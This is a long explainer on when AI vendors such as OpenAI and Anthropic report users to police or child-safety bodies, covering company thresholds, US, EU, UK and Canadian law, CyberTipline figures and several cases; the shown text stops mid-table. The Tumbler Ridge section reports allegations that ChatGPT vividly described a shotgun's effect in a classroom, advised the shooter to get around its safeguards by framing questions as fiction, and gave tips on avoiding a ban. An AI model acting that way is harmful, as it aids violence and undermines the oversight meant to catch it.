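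By April 2026, "may refer" had become "notify", the harm no longer had to be serious and physical, and the risk had to be credible as well as imminent. The new wording is closer to a commitment and seems to cover more cases, but it doesn't show how much referral decisions have changed.

In August 2025 OpenAI also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The referral threshold in its April statement still covers only harm to others. ChatGPT directs people at risk of suicide to crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. But OpenAI has added ways for someone close to the user to learn of the risk.

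In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the user's parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. OpenAI was still working out how and when to contact the authorities when it launched parental controls that month, according to its *Introducing parental controls*.

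According to OpenAI's 2026 help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents get notices only if they have linked their account to their child's, and only after trained reviewers have looked at the case. OpenAI may notify a parent of a serious self-harm concern, or of a ban on the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. Parents cannot read the conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent finds out if the teenager does. OpenAI does not mention the police on this page.

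OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched on 7 May, that lets adults name one other adult to receive a similar notice. That person has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. Staff then review the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in with the user. The message doesn't quote the chat. OpenAI doesn't promise to warn users in this way before referring them to the police.

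In October 2026 OpenAI announced a milder automatic response to violent conversations. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). It makes sense to require less certainty for this than for a referral, because a false alarm does much less harm when the user loses a chat than when it leads to a police visit.

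### How Anthropic's rules compare

Anthropic has published clear rules on CSAM but says less about when it would contact the police over a threat. According to its *CSAM Detection and Reporting*, the company calculates a perceptual hash of each image sent to its own services and compares it with NCMEC's database. If there is a match, it gives NCMEC information about the input and the account. Anthropic mentioned only hash matching in its reporting for early 2025 but had added classifiers by the next edition. It also reports people who coerce or entice a minor into sexual activity, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Anthropic Usage Policy*.

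The closest thing to a public standard on threats is in Anthropic's policy on government requests. Anthropic says there that it discloses user information only in certain circumstances, including an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death. The policy covers when the company might release data, but not what would make its staff contact the police on their own initiative. Staff do sometimes contact the police, and *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case in Florida. Brinsa found no published threshold for either of the two referrals he counted.

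| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company scans | Content and behaviour, using several kinds of automated system | Images, using hashes and classifiers for CSAM; classifiers also flag some conversations |
| Who reviews | Trained staff, with expert help in difficult cases | A Safeguards team |
| When it contacts the police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | No published threshold for its own referrals; allows disclosure in an emergency |
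| What it gives NCMEC | Information about the user and the child, and the content | Information about the input and the account |
| What the user hears | Learns of a ban and can appeal; no promise of notice about a referral | Gets a notice in CSAM cases; can look up how warnings and appeals work |

Neither company publishes a list of what it gives the police in a referral. In the Brazilian case, the user's lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell from that material whether the chatbot had discouraged the user, played along or treated the messages as fiction.

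These rules do not apply to other companies' chatbots. Google sets the policies for Gemini, Microsoft for Copilot, Meta for Meta AI and xAI for Grok. Google and Meta supply tools for detecting CSAM, but that does not show how either company handles conversations with its own chatbot. Google publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC but not the share that involve AI, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a news story from December 2025.

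### What users cannot look up

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the detailed criteria their staff use to decide on referrals. They may have good reason to keep some of this secret, because someone planning an attack could use a precise list of warning signs to avoid detection. That reason does not apply to totals and error rates. OpenAI does not say in its April statement how many conversations its software flags, how many of those its staff dismiss, or how often referrals turn out to be mistaken.

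OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests and of reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, but not the number of voluntary referrals. The company gave its first quarterly figure for referrals on 30 October. Rijo points out that it did not say which countries or agencies had received them, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no number of users or conversations for comparison.

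OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, it has not committed to specific figures. To show whether the reviewers are working well, the report would need to include at least the number of flags and referrals, and some measure of how many referrals were justified.

### Business accounts and local models

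How much of a conversation the vendor's staff can read depends on the account type. Consumer ChatGPT plans, including the paid Plus and Pro plans, do not offer zero data retention, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. OpenAI can therefore keep these users' text long enough for a reviewer to read it.

Developers build apps on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API. By default, OpenAI may keep their content for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse, according to an answer on its developer forum (*For how long does OpenAI Vision API stores processed images?*). An app's users may have no account with OpenAI. If OpenAI sees one of them trying to upload or generate CSAM, it notifies the developer and gives them a chance to ban that user. OpenAI bans developers who repeatedly fail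 to deal with the problem.

Some business customers can get stricter terms if OpenAI approves. OpenAI's *Your data* describes two options, zero data retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring. The second keeps customers' content out of the abuse logs, except for images and files in rare cases. Chakraborty (2026), in *OpenAI Previews ‘Private Safety Processing’ for ZDR Customers*, explains that OpenAI's staff cannot review content under zero retention. With either option, customers are responsible for making sure their users follow the rules, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of them.

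If an employee describes a planned attack to a company's chatbot under a zero-retention contract with OpenAI, OpenAI has no stored conversation for its staff to read. The employer might still have one, since "zero retention" may not apply to the employer's own records.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that even under these contracts, the company keeps images flagged as possible CSAM for manual review and reporting.

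Zero retention makes it hard to detect someone who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, because the vendor's system can't connect the requests if they aren't stored. In response, Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a different approach, a system called Private Safety Processing that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI planned to start offering the system in September.

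The OpenAI system gives customers more privacy, but its staff would have much less information. A reviewer who sees the signal without the text cannot tell whether the user is a criminal or a novelist, so OpenAI would probably have to ask the customer. Anthropic's staff could read the conversation, but so could an intruder who gained access to the stored data during those 30 days.

These checks don't apply to an open-weight model running locally without a connection to a vendor, because no vendor has a conversation to review or an account to ban. People with access to the computer could still report what they find on it. If the same model runs on a hosting company's servers, that company's policies apply.

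## What must vendors report by law, and what may they disclose?

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know about it, but there is no general federal duty to report a user who threatens to kill someone. A vendor may tell the police about such a threat, and a court can order the vendor to hand over the user's chats. EU law does require online services to report suspected threats to life, though it is unclear which chatbots this duty covers.

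| Kind of law | Who decides | Main US statute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Lawmakers, in advance | 18 U.S.C. 2258A | A user uploads CSAM |
| Permission to disclose | The vendor | 18 U.S.C. 2702 | A user describes an attack planned for tonight |
| Order to disclose | A court, or an agency with a subpoena | 18 U.S.C. 2703 | Detectives want a suspect's chats |

### The US duty to report child abuse

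Under Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report an apparent offence to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The statute sets no deadline in hours. If an offence seems to be planned or imminent, the provider may report it but does not have to.

The federal definition of this material covers pictures and videos, including computer-generated images that look just like a real child, but not written stories. This is consistent with OpenAI's practice of not always reporting people who ask for such stories.

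The REPORT Act, which took effect in May 2024, made three main changes:

- Providers must also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children.
- They must preserve the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days.
- The maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For later failures it rose from $300,000 to $1 million and $850,000.

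NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a one-year rise of 323% in reports of child sex trafficking and 158% in reports of enticement. NCMEC links both increases partly to the new reporting duty under the Act, so much of the rise may come from companies reporting what they used to leave out.

Providers must supply their own contact details and the facts that led to the report, but the law lets them decide whether to include the user's identity, location, files or messages. A report can therefore comply with the law and still give the police almost no useful information.

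Under Section 2258A, providers do not have to monitor users or search for offences. A vendor that scans every upload will have many reports to make and one that scans nothing may have almost none, but neither breaks this law.

### Why the law leaves searching to the company

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already found. In the same way, a vendor can scan its own servers under its own rules and pass on the results.

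This changes if the company searches on the government's behalf. If Congress ordered vendors to scan every chat, a defendant could argue that the scan was a warrantless government search and ask the court to exclude the evidence. A duty to search could therefore make some offenders harder to convict. A duty to report what a company already knows carries much less of this risk.

The police also have to limit their search to what the company saw. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, but NCMEC opened the email and looked at all four. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC had acted as part of the government, or as its agent, and had searched further than AOL. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed.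 Other appeals courts have allowed the police to open matched files without a warrant.

The disagreement matters for AI vendors because their classifiers also flag new files, which may never have been examined by anyone. If nobody at the vendor has viewed a file, the police probably have a weaker case for opening it without a warrant, so vendors have a legal as well as a practical reason for human review.

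### When a vendor may tell the police

Section 2702 generally forbids the services it covers from disclosing the contents of users' communications, with exceptions. One allows a report to NCMEC. Another allows disclosure to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers account records.

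No judge has to approve an emergency disclosure, and the section does not require the provider to tell the user. Canada's private-sector privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies, but the organisation must tell the person in writing without delay.

The US exception is broader than OpenAI's threshold for a referral, which is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. "Any person" includes the user, so the law would also let OpenAI alert the police about a user at immediate risk of suicide. OpenAI chose in 2025, as a matter of policy, not to refer such cases.

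The emergency exception wouldn't cover a report that someone is hiding income from the tax office, because nobody's life is in danger. If section 2702 applies, the vendor would need another exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of the vendor's own property. It is doubtful that accepting a long privacy policy counts as consent to such a report.

The police can also ask for an emergency disclosure, but the provider still decides whether to make one. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave user data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police. A vendor therefore has to check who is asking, and it has to do so quickly because a real request may concern someone who will die within hours.

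### When a vendor must hand over chats

Section 2703 requires stronger legal grounds for more private information:

| What investigators want | What they usually need | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login times and IP addresses | A subpoena, often without a judge | That the information is relevant to an investigation |
| Other account records | A court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
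| The text of chats | A warrant from a judge | Probable cause to believe that the chats contain evidence of a crime |

The last row describes usual practice more than the statute's wording. The statute, which dates from 1986, still lets investigators obtain some stored messages with less than a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since.

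OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account information without chat contents, 146 for contents and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. These figures include requests from outside the United States and do not show how many users the requests concerned.

Investigators can use a warrant to find out who wrote a particular chat. In a case that became public in October 2025, a suspected administrator of child abuse websites told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The prompts had nothing to do with the crime, but they could be used to identify his account, and investigators obtained a warrant for OpenAI's information about whoever had written them.

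Civil courts can also order disclosure. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A court order can therefore override a vendor's promise to delete conversations after 30 days. A vendor cannot hand over text it never stored. If the user runs a local model, the police would have to search the user's computer.

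### Do the US statutes cover chatbots?

The main US statutes do not mention chatbots but probably cover most hosted ones, although this is not clear. They apply to electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* also names these two kinds of business as having a duty to report.

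The first description fits email much better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's user is writing to the vendor's own machine. Courts have held that a business doesn't become a communication service just by exchanging messages with its customers. A chatbot that lets users message each other would fit the description better.

The second description seems to fit a chatbot better, since a chatbot processes the user's text and usually stores the conversation. Section 2702 also protects material created by processing what a customer sent, which could include the model's answers. But it protects the contents only if the service holds them solely to provide storage or processing, and isn't authorised to access them to provide any other service. A vendor that trains new models on its customers' chats may not meet those conditions. A user who opts out of training could then have more protection than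 a user of the same chatbot who doesn't.

If section 2702 doesn't apply to a vendor, it doesn't bar the vendor from sending a chat to the police. The vendor would still have to follow its own privacy policy and any applicable privacy law, and the police might still need a warrant under the Constitution. A vendor outside section 2258A would have no duty to report CSAM under that section, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies already report it.

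### The European Union's wider duty

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a hosting company becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities in the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't identify the country, it can inform Europol. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

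This duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen, so the danger need not be imminent. It also has a lower threshold than OpenAI's rule, at least on paper, because suspicion is enough. It would not normally cover a user at risk of suicide, since the article requires a suspected crime. Another article of the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

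It is unclear whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting. A saved chat history looks like information stored at the user's request, but the model's answers do not come from the user, and a chat that disappears after the session may not be stored in the relevant sense. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers some of its services, but not that Article 18 covers every chat. A cautious vendor would still have reason to report a serious threat to life, because EU data protection law allows disclosures to protect someone's vital interests.

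EU privacy rules for electronic communications restrict companies from scanning private messages, but a temporary exemption allowed voluntary scanning for CSAM from 2021. In 2024 lawmakers extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a further extension to April 2028 while negotiations over a permanent law continued. Scanning after 3 April 2026 needs a renewed exemption or another legal basis.

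The exemption probably matters less for chatbots than for messaging apps, because it concerns services that carry messages between people, and a conversation with a model has only one person in it. A vendor that scans such conversations must still follow the general data protection rules.

### The United Kingdom's reporting duty

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content to the National Crime Agency. It covers search services and services where users can encounter each other's content. Companies based in the UK must report all such content they detect and have not already reported, while foreign companies must report such content if it is linked to the UK. The Act leaves the start date, format and deadlines to regulations. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

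The reporting duty does not cover threats of violence. It also may not apply to chatbots that neither search several websites nor let users share content with others, because Ofcom has explained that the Act covers chatbots that do either. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

### Canada's bill on threats of violence

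Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would create legal duties for large chatbot services but would not require them to report threats to the police. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The bill's crisis rule applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone else. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment, so an automated message would not be enough.

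The bill addresses reporting to the police mainly by requiring public disclosure. Each service would have to publish a digital safety plan, including any criteria it uses to decide when to report a risk of death or serious injury to the police. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, explains that the plan must also describe how often the service uses its procedure for making these reports. A company with no such procedure could apparently comply without creating one. The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

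The regulator could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, a court could impose up to C$20 million or 5%. A company could defend itself by showing it had taken due care.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues in the Epoch Times that these penalties would push companies to monitor everything and send false alarms to the police. He points out that a service can't find the conversations it must interrupt without scanning many lawful ones. This point is strong, since software would have to check each message in some way. He also suggests that the bill's "crisis intervention services" could include the police, but DLA Piper describes the duty as directing the user to help, not sending the conversation to anyone. The pressure to over-report would come from the fines and the published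 figures, and its strength would depend on the regulator's guidance.

British Columbia welcomed the online safety bill, though its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said it had shortfalls (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

The bill is not yet law. On 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left, and it will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) points out that the government has also left dozens of important issues to later regulations. DLA Piper expects that all the provisions could take years to come into force.

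### What US states have done

Most of the new state laws on chatbots concern suicide and self-harm. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by the middle of the year. Companion chatbots are designed to simulate a continuing personal relationship, and many of the laws exempt tools for business or customer service. All twelve require a procedure for directing people at risk to help such as the 988 crisis line. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to users who talk about harming others or about imminent violence.

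Directing a user to a crisis line is different from reporting them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* makes companies report to the attorney general each year on their self-harm procedure, but specifies that it does not require them to disclose confidential information.

Some bills would go further. One described by the California State Assembly would require a warning the first time a user makes a credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. A second such statement within 72 hours would pause the chatbot until a human moderator read the statement in context and decided what to do under the company's policy. A Virginia bill comes closer to a duty to call the police, but it concerns danger to the user. MultiState's list of states that had passed a companion chatbot law by mid-2026 did not include Virginia.

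| Measure | Status | What sets it off | What the company must do, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34 | In committee | An expressed intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone | Interrupt the chat immediately and direct the user to a human crisis service |
| Connecticut and Rhode Island | Enacted | Expressions of self-harm, harm to others or imminent violence | Follow a procedure for referring the user to crisis help |
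| California crisis bill | Proposed | A credible statement of intent to harm oneself or others | Warn the user; after a second statement within 72 hours, pause until a person reviews it |
| Virginia bill | Proposed | Knowledge that a user faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police within 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours |

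SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to alert the authorities to critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The duty does not cover ordinary threats by users, such as a man telling a chatbot that he plans to shoot his neighbour.

New York can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks its AI companion law. California's 2025 AI companion law lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

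On 3 December 2026 a coalition of state and local prosecutors also urged companies to voluntarily expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports standards that would make CyberTipline reports more useful to investigators, but it does not propose a duty to report threats of violence.

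### What the CyberTipline figures mean

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 1.5 million of them had some link to generative AI. There were only 67,000 such reports in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is more than twentyfold, but one company accounts for most of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks down the total, with all figures rounded:

| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
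|---|---|
| Amazon, material found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies, material found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI tool, or altering one with it, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chats | 3,000 |
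| Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | 133,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scanning data it had gathered for training and finding copies of known illegal images, not from people asking a chatbot for such images. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, says that all of the hundreds of thousands of reports Amazon had made by then came from these matches. Amazon removed the material before training, but child safety officials complained that it had not told them where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). NCMEC could not use the reports to find an offender or a victim. Excluding Amazon's reports, those linked to AI still came to about 330,000, nearly five times the total for 2024.

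OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. That does not mean 126,597 offenders. OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about the same user or file, and that the total includes supplementary reports. A rough formula shows what can make the count rise:

$$R = C \times d \times m$$

*R* is the number of reports, *C* the number of incidents on the service, *d* the share that the company detects and *m* the average number of reports per detected incident. If a better classifier raises *d* from 20% to 40%, *R* doubles even if people behave the same way. A company that makes very few reports may have few offenders on its service or may not be looking for them.

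More than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had occurred. NCMEC names 12 companies whose reports had this problem more than half the time, including Amazon's AI services, xAI, the image company Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. It noted significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

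Companies also often fail to label AI-generated abuse material when they report it, so their labels are a poor guide to how much exists. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000.

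## Are the right cases being reported?

Nobody outside the vendors can tell whether the right cases are being reported, because the public sees only those that reach a newspaper, a court or a police file. They include one case where a vendor failed to report before a school shooting in Canada, and several where a vendor reported threats that its own staff did not take very seriously.

### Tumbler Ridge

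On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and a teacher at the local secondary school and wounded more than two dozen others, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. She killed herself afterwards.

OpenAI's software flagged the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Staff then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her account but did not report her to the police. On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary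 (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

Some employees had disagreed at the time. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the chats described several scenarios involving gun violence. Some staff thought the chats showed an intention to commit real violence, and several urged senior leaders to alert the police. The software had already found the right account, so a better classifier would not have changed the outcome. The failure came at the last step, when the company applied its threshold for reporting.

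The word "imminent" may explain much of it. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who asked in June whether violence was about to happen might have been right to answer no. That question works for a man leaving the house with a gun, but not for a teenager who may return to the same idea for months.

The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second account that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. It had already contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her after the attack, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

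In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses. But OpenAI's April statement still requires an "imminent and credible risk", so the change is mostly in how staff apply those words.

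It is also unclear when the change happened. O'Leary said the work with outside experts took place "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, reviewing old bans might have found hers in time. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP.

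OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

In September, the magazine Mother Jones published an account of some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and attention moved from what OpenAI had failed to report to what the chatbot had told her. In the account, ChatGPT vividly describes how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advises her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) cautions that the article does not describe its sources. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave her tips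 on avoiding another ban. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the federal government said the account raised "serious questions" and that its journalist was still seeking answers from OpenAI.

OpenAI faces several lawsuits. In an amended complaint filed in a US federal court in California on 8 December, the plaintiffs allege that the attacker played out the attack dozens of times with ChatGPT in fictional scenarios and that it helped her 3D-print a high-capacity magazine, CBS News reports. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the plaintiffs are right about the fictional scenarios, these could have misled reviewers as well as the chatbot, since such a chat looks like somebody writing a story.

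Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved those eight people. The police would have had eight months to visit her, speak to her family and ask about guns, but they might have concluded, as OpenAI did, that they had no evidence beyond her words.

### A diary entry in Florida

Seven months after the shooting, Anthropic did report a user in Florida. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports that she also called the situation a "last chance".

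According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The woman's statements were severe enough to go to a team of human reviewers, who reported them. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said she later told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". This account comes only from the police because Anthropic has not commented publicly on the case.

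She faces a felony charge under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where defendants enter a plea, for 2 November. News coverage up to early December reports no plea or verdict.

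The diary remark could matter in court because the Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that allows another person to see them. Her lawyer could argue that people don't write diaries for others to read. The prosecution could reply that Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats and did read this one.

The reviewers' decision is hard to fault given what they knew. She had named a target and mentioned a weapon within a day, which would justify a call under almost any threshold. But the charge does not show that they prevented a shooting. The crime is the threat itself, so even a conviction would not establish that she meant to carry it out.

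### Threats against Anthropic

The clearest view of how a vendor uses its discretion comes from police files in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises records that another local outlet, the San Francisco Standard, reviewed. Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices at least nine times in 2026. Five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or with customer support, and in all five the company gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses. Three of the five cases are known in some detail:

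| When | What the user wrote | What Anthropic's employee told the police | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | That he would come to the office with his pistol, after failing to get a refund | Credible, because a background check found past violence, although the man lives in Oklahoma and Anthropic has no office there | He says the company was right to report him, and still uses Claude |
| 29 July | That a bomb would reach the headquarters that afternoon | Not credible, since no attack had happened; the offices were closed that week | Unclear whether the police arrested anyone |
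| August | That he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights" | Not worried for his own safety, but wanted the incident on record | He says he was joking; no arrest or charge by 4 September |

Both reports came oddly late for emergencies. Anthropic reported the July threat the day after the bomb was supposed to go off. The August user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and the company told the police at nine the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Either the staff thought lives were in danger and acted far too slowly, or they were reporting for another reason, such as keeping a record in case the person tried again. That can be a sensible reason, but users would not guess it from a rule about imminent harm.

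Anthropic's current privacy policy, in force since 10 September, fits such reports better. It lets the company share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Unlike the company's policy on government requests, it does not require the harm to be imminent.

In these cases Anthropic was also the target. Any business may call the police about a bomb threat, and the danger to staff was real. A few days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in the lobby who said an executive would be killed. But unlike most businesses, Anthropic holds its customers' private conversations. A vendor's reviewers can weigh a user's threat against a stranger with some detachment, which is harder when the threat is against their own chief executive.

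Daniel Boguslaw, writing in The American Prospect, puts these reports in the context of a security programme that tracks "persons of interest" and monitors activists who oppose AI. He objects that in the August case Anthropic named the user but refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. Withholding the messages gives the user some privacy, since the police would need legal grounds to get them, but it also means officers have to judge a threat from the accuser's summary. The Brazilian user's lawyer makes a similar complaint about what OpenAI handed over.

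Anthropic seems to have acted differently in a case involving South Korea. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that after a man threatened Anthropic's headquarters, the company gave the FBI both the messages and his user data. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials.

### Over 200 referrals

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter of 2026, or slightly more than two a day. It sent NCMEC about 63,000 child safety reports per quarter in the first half of the year, roughly 300 times as many. Referrals to the police over violence are rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it is impossible to tell whether they are too rare without a breakdown of the total.

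The company did say the referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots", and linked to two news stories in support. Rijo describes both. One is the Brazilian case, in which, over two months, a 36-year-old farmer had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The other is about cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida.

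The Brazilian case may well be a success, since a child could have been in real danger. But 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred the man before the third quarter began, which means its best public example is not one of the 200.

The safety report due in early 2027 may give more detail about these referrals, since it will cover July to December 2026.

### What would show whether the referrals are accurate

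Two rates matter. The first is the share of referrals that were justified, and the second is the share of dangerous users whom the vendor referred:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{J}{J+F}\qquad\qquad\text{sensitivity}=\frac{J}{J+M}$$

*J* is the number of justified referrals, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of dangerous users the vendor did not refer. Suppose 50 of 200 referrals were justified, a precision of 25%. OpenAI's sensitivity would be 83% if it had missed 10 other dangerous users and 10% if it had missed 450, but the published total would be the same in both cases.

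Working out these rates takes figures from every stage:

| Figure | What it would reveal | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
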